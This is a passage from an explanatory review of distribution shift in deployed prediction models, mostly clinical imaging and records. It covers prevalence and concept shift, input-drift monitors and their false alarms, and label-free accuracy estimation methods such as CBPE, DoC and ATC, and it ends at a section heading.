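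With real inputs the weights are hard to estimate, because x may consist of hundreds of measurements and a handful of source patients with very large weights can dominate the result. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the full ratio. Its method sorts each input, and the model's prediction, into ten bins, then chooses the most even set of weights that gives every bin the share it has in the target data. The paper reports estimates 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods, but notes that no reweighting method can be expected to be accurate if the two populations are so different that no single model could do well in both.

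For prevalence shift, Lipton and colleagues proposed black-box shift estimation. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) carry over from the source population, so the flag rate depends on only one unknown, the prevalence:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence at Hospital B gives (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. The analyst then reweights Hospital A's ill patients by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and its healthy patients by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which gives the table's second row. With more than two conditions, solving for their prevalences means inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method by 1966.

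The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. If those rates are close, a small error in the overall flag rate causes a large error in the estimated prevalence. At Hospital B, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.7 points. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

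Unlabelled data can sometimes refute prevalence shift. Under prevalence shift, Hospital B's flag rate would lie between 20%, if nobody were ill, and 80%, if everybody were, so a rate of 10% in a large sample would rule it out. Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check, in which the analyst reweights the source cases by the estimated prevalences and tests whether their inputs match the target's. A mismatch is evidence against prevalence shift, but a match does not prove it, because covariate shift could produce any mix of the inputs found in the source population.

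Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, loosened both assumptions. Under their sparse joint shift, the condition and a small set of inputs, I, may change together in any way. The remaining inputs must look the same as before among patients who share a condition and the same values for the inputs in I:

p_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_s(x_rest | x_I, y).

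Prevalence shift is the special case in which I is empty.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on government records of COVID-19 tests. In their source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In their target data, they raised this to 50% of younger people and 80% of older people to simulate a variant that affected older people more. The true gap in the model's accuracy between the source and target data was 15.5 percentage points. Their method estimated a gap of 16.7 points, black-box shift estimation 26.3, and an importance-weighting method 1.6.

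That test favoured their method because they had built the shift to fit its assumption. On real differences between American states or between years, the method's typical error was 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the two rival methods. In one of the three datasets, a version of it did slightly worse than black-box shift estimation. The guarantee also requires the unaffected inputs to carry enough information about the condition, and it fails if more than half the inputs may shift. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) identifies inconsistencies in the proposed algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

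### The cost of a wrong assumption

An analyst who picks the wrong assumption can do worse than one who ignores the shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated two causes of a drop in recorded listening. In one, subscribers were listening less, which made them more likely to leave. In the other, a software fault set the activity figures of half the users to zero, although their habits had not changed.

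They then used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. Importance weighting assumes that the people have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and borrows the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| Cause of the drop | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
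|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method beat the assumption of no change only when its own assumption was true, and neither did when both causes were at work.

Medical records have the same ambiguity. Ji and colleagues found that insurance claims for diabetes fell in 2020 while prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. This suggests that people were as ill as before but saw their doctors less. The absence of a diabetes claim had become weaker evidence that a patient didn't have diabetes.

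### How common concept shift is

How useful these methods are depends on how often p(y|x) stays the same between the training and deployment populations, or changes only because prevalence changes. Researchers can measure this only where they have labels from both.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. They trained models on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) from one place or year and applied them to another, using American census records and data on taxi trips and road accidents. They divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in p(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given inputs x. To do this, they reweighted both populations to a shared mix of inputs, so any remaining difference in accuracy had to come from p(y|x).

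One paper reports on 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, more than half the loss came from a change in p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. A model that predicted income lost 10.3 points when it was moved from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from p(y|x). A taxi model lost 16.1 points when it was moved from New York to Bogotá, all of it from p(y|x). Changes over time looked different. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from p(y|x).

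*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), an expanded version of the study, again found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind of shift, this time in eight datasets and 172 pairs. All such percentages are estimates. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) proposes separate measures for the three kinds of shift but warns that a finite sample does not allow exact measurement.

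Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have very different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because of differences in the local economy, which the census form does not record. Hospital records also leave out a lot, including much about how patients live. Lipton and colleagues make the theoretical point that if an unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the condition, neither covariate shift nor prevalence shift holds exactly.

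These results are strong evidence against assuming covariate shift when a model that uses tabular records moves to a new place. They are weaker evidence about prevalence shift, because the method divides each loss into only two parts and a change in prevalence would usually show up at least partly as a change in p(y|x). The results also don't carry over directly to medical images. Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to produce the label. This expectation is more plausible when the label is a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray than when it is a cancer diagnosis two years later.

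Ji and colleagues studied change over time in medicine, using the insurance records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They examined 1,010 prediction tasks, each consisting of one outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on that year's data clearly outperformed one trained on the previous year's. By this test, 9.7% of tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, but 93.0% had shifted for at least one group of patients. Nearly two thirds of the population-wide shifts occurred in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care.

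The 93.0% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers used an algorithm to search for groups in which the older model did worse, and a group could be small. Neither percentage separates concept shift from the other kinds of shift. Still, the gap between them is a reason to be wary of applying any single assumption to a whole hospital, because p(y|x) may stay the same for most patients while changing for those with heart failure.

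### Patients unlike any in the source population

Covariate shift also requires that every kind of patient in the target population occur in the source population. Suppose that 100 of Hospital B's 1,000 patients are children and Hospital A treated only adults. For a child, p_s(x) is zero, so the weight p_t(x)/p_s(x) is undefined. A program that computes the weighted average from Hospital A's patients will return a figure based only on adults, without a warning. If the model is right for 80% of Hospital B's 900 adults, its accuracy over all 1,000 patients could be anywhere from 72%, if it is wrong about every child, to 82%, if it is right about every child.

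Concept shift is not well defined for these patients. It is usually measured as the average difference between p_s(y|x) and p_t(y|x), but p_s(y|x) has no definite value for an input that never occurs in the source. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this measure can therefore take arbitrary values when the two populations do not contain the same kinds of cases. The paper proposes pairing each source case with similar target cases and comparing their labels. This gives a well-defined number and an upper limit on the model's error in the target population, provided that the model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change. But the method requires labelled cases from both populations, so a new hospital would still need labels.

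A lack of overlap may be normal for medical images. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly. When a network can do this, almost no image from one hospital closely resembles an image from the other, so there are almost no comparable raw images for importance weighting to use. An analyst can instead weight on a summary of the image, such as the model's score, but must then assume that a given score corresponds to the same probability of disease at both hospitals.

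Garg and colleagues measured how much harder it is to estimate accuracy without labels when cases are unfamiliar. They trained image classifiers on broad categories, then tested them on subtypes seen in training and on new subtypes of the same categories. For one set of animal categories, their estimator, which relies on the model's confidence, misjudged accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points on altered images of familiar subtypes and 11.4 points on new ones. Every other method they tried also did worse on new subtypes.

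New diseases cause a similar problem for black-box shift estimation because it requires every condition in the target population to appear in the source data. A model trained before 2020 to sort chest X-rays into "healthy" and "bacterial pneumonia" had no category for COVID-19. It would have put each COVID-19 patient into one of those two categories, and the method would have counted these patients as a change in the prevalence of bacterial pneumonia.

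## A change in the inputs is not the same as harm

Unlike estimating accuracy without labels, detecting a change in the inputs requires no assumption about how the new patients differ. Many monitoring tools detect only such changes. They raise an alarm when recent inputs no longer resemble earlier ones, and a person then has to work out what the alarm means.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims about a change in a model's inputs: that a statistical test can detect it, that it affects what the model uses, and that it worsens a stated measure of performance. Suppose a hospital's X-ray machines start printing the date in a corner of each image. A test that compares images may detect this, but a model that ignores the corners will return the same scores as before. Now suppose a software upgrade brightens the images and every patient's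 score rises by 0.02. The change affects the model's output, but the model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. If the extra 0.02 moves many healthy patients over the alert threshold, positive predictive value (PPV) falls, and the change is harmful by that measure.

### How an input monitor works

Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose what to compare, how to measure the difference, and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

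Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so most monitors first reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the images vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, and the compressed version serves as the representation. The deployed model's own output scores can also be used. The monitor cannot detect changes in anything the representation leaves out. Badea and colleagues made six changes that lay entirely outside the 64 principal components they had kept, and their PCA monitor missed all six.

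For a single number, such as a patient's age or a model's score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of cases at or below z. If 30% of the old patients and 45% of the new ones are under 50, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the statistic is 0.15. A representation with 32 numbers needs 32 such tests, which gives chance 32 opportunities to raise an alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% leaves about 0.16% for each.

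Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a similarity κ between two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average κ between old cases + average κ between new cases − 2 × average κ between an old case and a new one.

If the two groups come from the same population, the average similarity within each group is about equal to the average across them, and MMD² is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group but 0.55 across them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10.

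The remaining common method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on cases it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, guessing would get 59 or more out of 100 right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence that the old and new cases differ. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals from their X-rays was in effect a test of this kind.

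A permutation test sets the alarm level for MMD. Badea and colleagues took 200 reference cases and 200 new ones and computed the MMD between them. They then pooled the 400 cases and made 999 random splits into two groups of 200, computing the MMD for each split. If b of the splits gave an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. An alarm at the 5% level (p < 0.05) therefore requires b to be at most 48.

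Studies disagree on which method detects the most shifts. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in two collections of small images and did best with KS tests on the model's output scores, which detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina from California and did best with the trained classifier. Only the classifier detected the shift when the new photographs came from women alone, and it did so 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images. The monitored model, which screens for diabetic eye disease, had a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.98 for both women and men, so by those two measures the shift did not harm its performance.

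Rabanser and colleagues had similar results when they trained a model on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

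A small p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but even a trivial difference produces one if the monitor compares enough cases. Whether the monitor raises an alarm therefore depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the change.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on a real change in the data rather than a simulated one. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network checked each image for 14 findings. In early 2020, lung patterns typical of COVID-19 went from uncommon to frequent, and people with other illnesses came to hospital less.

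The team compared samples of 500 images from successive periods, using MMD on a representation that combined an autoencoder's output with the network's scores. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both after a delay. The AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

The flat AUROC does not prove that the model was safe to use throughout. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average does not measure how well the model would have helped doctors looking for it. The labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, which can also make errors when the patients change. Averages can also hide changes in performance on individual findings. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, every average measure changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

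They then replaced a growing share of the new sample with images of men, and found that detection depended largely on sample size. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the new sample. If half the patients are normally men, that raises the share of men to 70%. With 500 images in each, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced 50% of the new sample. So 500 images were enough to detect a pandemic but not a large change in the proportion of men. A big radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, so its alarm may come too late to help.

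The alarm's sensitivity also varied between patient groups for reasons the team could not explain. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 set it off, but for patients aged 65 or over it took an extra 30%.

### An alarm when every output is unchanged

Kore and colleagues could show that drift and average performance came apart, but not whether the drift had affected anything the model used. Badea and colleagues built a test in which they knew the answer. They took two public networks for reading chest X-rays and ran them on images from the US National Institutes of Health. Each network turns an image into a representation h of 1,024 numbers. Its last layer converts these into 18 scores:

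z = Wh + b,

where W is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed list of constants. Some changes to h have no effect on z. If a score were simply the first number minus the second, adding 5 to both would change the representation and leave the score alone. In general, any change δ for which Wδ = 0 gives W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. Most directions have this property, because 1,024 numbers feed only 18 scores.

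The team shifted every image's representation in such a direction, by three different amounts in each of the two networks. None of the 18 scores changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. A monitor that compared representations using PCA and MMD raised an alarm in all six cases, while one that compared the scores for five findings raised none.

Because these shifts are artificial and may not resemble anything that happens in a hospital, Badea and colleagues also tested ten types of change to the images themselves, such as brightness, blur, rotation and noise, each at three strengths. On average over the two networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these 30 conditions and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised one or two false alarms in 30 trials. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay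 in directions that could not affect the five scores, so most of what the representation monitor detected was irrelevant to the predictions. For a change in a random direction the figure would be 99.5%, so the altered images did affect the scores more than chance would predict.

The gap between 97% and 52% does not show which alarms mattered. To find out, the team used labels to measure harm, mainly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent). They then tested how well each unlabelled signal could predict that harm. For each signal, they fitted a line relating it to the harm in one network, using nine types of image change, and used the line to predict the harm from the tenth type in the other network. The baseline always predicted the average harm of the nine types.

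The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted how much worse the Brier score would get, with a typical error of 0.0068 against 0.0148 for the baseline. Two other signals based on outputs also beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, but neither signal based on the PCA representation did. The monitor that detected almost every change did not help with this prediction.

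### Harm depends on the measure

Badea and colleagues repeated the exercise with other measures of harm, and the ranking changed. The table gives each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so a figure below 1 means the signal helped.

| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
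| MMD on the PCA representation | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average change in probabilities was the best signal for the Brier score but worse than useless for AUROC. One reason is that a uniform rise in the probabilities does not change the ranking, as with the brightened images. The Brier score is also calculated from the same probabilities as this signal, so the two are linked by construction. MMD on the probabilities was seldom the best signal but beat the baseline on every measure, so it is a reasonable choice when the kind of harm to expect is unknown. Only the Brier results went through a planned significance test, so the results in the other columns are only suggestive.

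The study has weaknesses that affect these rankings more than the results for the six artificial shifts. Before starting, the team required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 from each network. The networks reached 0.733 and 0.714, and the plan did not cover what to do if both failed. The team kept them, disclosed this, and limited its claims. The low scores cannot affect the results for the artificial shifts, which follow from algebra, but different changes might harm a better model. The 30 conditions are also computer edits of images from one source. None of them reproduces a new hospital or a change in how common a disease is or how doctors work.

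A follow-up with two other types of network (AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772) again produced six representation alarms and no output alarms when the outputs were unchanged. When the team raised all five scores by a constant, the output monitor detected all four of the larger increases, which worsened the Brier score, while the representation monitor detected none. The PCA signals beat the baseline for the Brier score in this follow-up, so they do not always fail as they did in the main experiment.

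The same change in patients can be harmful and helpful at once, as Koch and colleagues' retinal photographs show. The model was right about referral 90% of the time in people who also had another condition, such as cataract or glaucoma, and 94% of the time in people without one. But its sensitivity was 0.82 in the first group and 0.58 in the second. If a clinic began to see more patients with another condition, the model would be less accurate overall but would miss a smaller share of the disease.

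The problem also exists outside medicine. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how a radio signal was distorted on its way to a mobile-phone mast. They could measure the error without labels by hiding part of a known test signal and checking how well the model reconstructed it. Yet in one simulation, always switching to the method with the lowest measured error left 33% to 39% of data blocks unreadable, while using a conventional method throughout left 16% to 17% unreadable.

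### Identifying the kind of shift

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what to fix. When a disease becomes more or less common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. The same adjustment can make the model worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a procedure to distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift in images without labels:

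1. Compare the new images with reference images by the model's output scores, using KS tests, and by a general-purpose representation, using MMD. If neither differs, stop.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, and resample the reference images so that they have that prevalence.
3. Compare the representations again. If the difference has gone, prevalence shift explains it.
4. If a difference remains, covariate shift is present. Compare the scores again. If they differed at first but match after resampling, prevalence has changed as well.

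The procedure needs both comparisons because each misses some changes that the other detects. In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the output scores were better than the representations at detecting changes in prevalence. But they detected less than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in chest X-rays. With 250 mammography examinations, they detected only 25% of changes in the mix of machines, while nearly all the representations detected at least 80%. With 500 images, the full procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 89% of shifts caused by different equipment. It needed 1,000 images to identify 85% of cases in which both prevalence and equipment had changed.

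Roschewitz and colleagues count an undetected change in the sex ratio as a miss. But if the model works equally well for both sexes, an alarm would be a false one for someone who wants to know only whether the model is still accurate.

The procedure is also limited by what can be inferred from unlabelled data. Resampling the imaginary Hospital A's patients to 20% prevalence would reproduce Hospital B's 320 flags exactly, so the procedure would report a prevalence shift even if the true cause were covariate shift. It did well in tests because the covariate shifts there, such as a different scanner, altered the images in ways that a change in prevalence could not explain. It has no category for concept shift, and it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients.

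### The case for monitoring inputs

Input monitoring takes little compute and can run on the day the images arrive. Badea and colleagues' representation monitor took about two milliseconds to check 200 images once the network had processed them.

Input monitoring works best on gross errors, such as a child's X-ray sent to a model for adult chests, which can be recognized as errors without labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, mostly researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated the wrong kind of image entering a model's queue. Their monitor detected a switch from chest X-rays to other X-rays immediately, a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day, and CT scans taken at the wrong angle within a few days.

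They used a control chart called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on any one day:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k).

Here x is the day's average distance from the reference images, μ is its normal value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation (σ/2). The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, commonly 4σ. If the daily average rises by one σ and stays there, S grows by half a σ each day and passes the limit on day nine. A chart that checks each day separately and raises an alarm only for deviations above 3σ would miss this shift. Lowering the limit speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

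A hospital can also use an alarm to decide when to pay for labels. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift to trigger a new performance test, and point out that it can expose a flaw in an ongoing audit. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men, so the overall error rate is 9.2%. If women become 90% of patients, the rate rises to 18.8%. An audit that keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women a month will still produce an estimate of about 9.2%.

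After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a hospital first label the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then check the model on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the cases. This check cannot measure the model's overall accuracy, because it uses cases picked for being unusual.

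The best evidence that alarms can coincide with real harm comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs. It detected a shift when they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It detected none between men and women, or when two hospitals upgraded a heart test. When it detected a shift, the model also performed worse, either overall or for some groups of patients. After the changes in blood testing, for example, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

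Updating the model after each alarm also worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it alone. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unaltered model during the pandemic. That would mean the unaltered model was at best barely better than guessing, so the finding that updates helped is more believable than the reported size of the gain. Because the team chose shifts it had reason to think might matter, the results do not show what share of alarms in everyday use would indicate harm.

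### False alarms and missed changes

The share of alarms that point to harm could be small. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a fresh batch of cases every day, raises about 18 false alarms a year. If a harmful shift happens once a year and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 19 points to it. Real but harmless changes add more alarms, and Nguyen and colleagues object that monitors based on shift offer no guarantee against these.

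Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running five detectors for 30 simulated days on census records that had not changed. The population stability index, a measure popular in industry, sorts each input into ten bins and compares the share of cases in each. At the usual threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on between one and two days with 200. With 50 records, each bin holds about five, so chance alone changes the shares a great deal. MMD raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the changes in age that Singh later introduced. KS tests did best, raising less than one false alarm in 30 days and detecting the largest change on up to 90% of days.

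These results come from one dataset, and the false alarm counts are puzzling. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction sharply reduced false alarms, but the tables list the same counts with and without it. Without the correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, far more than the tables show.

Frequent false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. They then miss genuine warnings, and the degradation goes unnoticed.

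Stricter statistics do not solve the whole problem, because some changes are real and expected. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, give the example of a skin lesion model at a clinic where patients' ages vary with the time of day. The model was trained on patients of all ages and performs well on them. But the mix of ages in any few hours will differ from the training data, so a test for whether the two match could keep raising alarms, and staff could miss the one caused by a broken camera. They recommend letting staff declare age as an expected source of variation, so that the monitor reacts only to differences that age cannot explain.

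Monitors can also raise fewer false alarms than their stated rate. Many compare a sliding window of recent cases, so each test reuses most of the data from the one before. In Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments, such monitors raised false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the stated rate. This also means they take longer to detect real changes than their owners intended.

Staff should respond to an alarm according to what the monitor compares. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that a hospital first work with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to look for the root cause. Badea and colleagues add that if the representation has changed but the outputs have not, staff should check the scanners, the image processing and the source of the images. They would withdraw or recalibrate a model only if there were further evidence, such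 as a change in its outputs or labels showing worse performance, or if a rule agreed beforehand required it.

No choice of threshold helps with pure concept shift, in which the input distribution stays the same and only the right answers change. Cobb and Van Looveren note that a monitor without labels has nothing to detect in that case. Fraud is an extreme example, because fraudsters have a reason to keep the inputs looking normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which they change their methods without changing the overall pattern of transactions. An input monitor would raise no alarm during such an attack, so a bank that tested its model only after an alarm would not test it.

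## Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

An input monitor can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but not how many more predictions are now wrong. Label-free performance estimation aims to estimate that number from unlabelled cases in the target population alone. Most methods start with the model's confidence score for each prediction. If a model is well calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong, as are about 400 of every 1,000 with a confidence of 0.6. A hospital where low-confidence predictions are more common should therefore expect more errors, and it can estimate how many before it has any diagnoses.

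The calculation depends on each confidence score corresponding to the same accuracy in the new population as in the old one. Suppose predictions with a confidence of 0.9 were right 90% of the time at the old hospital but are right only 70% of the time at the new one. The scores may look the same as before, even though the error rate for these predictions has tripled.

### Adding up the scores

Let p be the model's estimated probability that a patient is ill. The confidence score s is p if the model flags the patient and 1 − p if it does not. The simplest estimate is the average confidence:

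estimated accuracy = average of s over the target patients.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extended this to the whole confusion matrix with a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). A flagged patient with p = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. An unflagged patient with p = 0.1 counts as 0.1 of a false negative and 0.9 of a true negative. The totals are:

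- true positives = sum of p over flagged patients
- false positives = sum of (1 − p) over flagged patients
- false negatives = sum of p over unflagged patients
- true negatives = sum of (1 − p) over unflagged patients

Sensitivity, positive predictive value (PPV) and the other measures follow from these four numbers.

CBPE assumes that the scores are calibrated in the target population. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, its estimates of the confusion matrix are right on average and become more precise with more cases. The method also gives a range around each estimate. In simulations where the scores were calibrated by construction, the 95% ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time.

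At the imaginary Hospital B, the model flags 320 of 1,000 patients. As at Hospital A, it gives each flagged patient a 0.8 probability of having the illness and each of the others 0.2. From these scores, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) calculates the confusion matrix that covariate shift implies, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8. If the illness has instead become rarer, the true PPV is 0.5.

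Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight tabular datasets from the TableShift benchmark, each with a source population and a shifted one. The table shows results for five, all in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed rates.

| Records | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target | Calibration error in target | Error of CBPE's accuracy estimate in target |
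|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 95.7 | 87.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6 | 62.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Diabetes | 87.7 | 83.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Hypertension | 67.0 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 94.2 | 58.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

CBPE tracked nearly all of the 7.8-point fall in the college data. In the diabetes data, its error was almost as large as the fall. In the tutoring data, it still estimated accuracy at about 90% when the model was right 58.6% of the time and nearly half of the model's positive predictions were wrong.

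The tutoring estimates varied by only about a point from one sample of 500 cases to the next. A narrow range around an estimate therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the range accounts for chance but not for confidence scores that no longer match the model's accuracy. The smallest errors in the table also look smaller than a hospital could expect from one month's data, because they appear to be averages over 1,000 samples in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

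### Corrections learned in the source population

Neural networks are often overconfident even on cases from the population they were trained on. Two methods correct for this using labelled validation cases from that population.

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the known accuracy and subtracts any fall in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (average validation confidence − average target confidence).

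Suppose a model is right for 80% of validation cases, with an average confidence of 88%, and its average confidence at a new hospital is 78%. DoC subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from the validation accuracy, which gives an estimate of 70%, whereas the plain average gives 78%. DoC assumes that the model is still overconfident by eight points at the new hospital, as it was in validation. Some versions instead fit a line to estimate how much accuracy usually falls for each point that confidence drops.

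Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts cases below a threshold t. It chooses t so that

share of validation cases with s < t = validation error rate,

and then estimates

target error rate = share of target cases with s < t.

In the example, the validation error rate is 20%, so t is chosen so that 200 of 1,000 validation cases fall below it. If 350 of 1,000 cases at the new hospital fall below the same t, the estimated error rate is 35% and the estimated accuracy is 65%.

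Some validation cases below the threshold t are right, but an equal number above it are wrong, so the accuracy estimate is still correct. ATC assumes that these two groups will also be the same size in the target population. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal threshold could be different there. Even so, with the threshold set on validation data, ATC's errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. It did less well on unfamiliar cases, such as the new subtypes of animals.

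Now suppose that the model gives wrong answers with high confidence for another 100 of the patients at the new hospital, perhaps because a mark left by the scanner resembles a sign of illness. Their scores stay above t, so ATC still counts 350 cases below the threshold and estimates 65% accuracy. But 450 answers are wrong, and the true accuracy is 55%. Average confidence and DoC would miss these errors too, because confident mistakes do not lower the average.

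The plain average, DoC and ATC give accuracy estimates of 78%, 70% and 65% from the same scores, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled data which is closest. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulations of covariate shift, average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but that the ranking was "heavily case-dependent".

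Confident errors also occur with real X-rays. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, and ran them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. They used a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. It highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where one network was confident and right about a collapsed lung, and in all eight of that network's confident false alarms.

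The pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned where collapsed lungs tend to appear in the Stanford images rather than what they look like. Such a shortcut can produce the same high confidence whether or not the lung has collapsed. But eight images is a small sample, and this kind of highlighting is only suggestive.

### Errors of the estimates on chest X-rays

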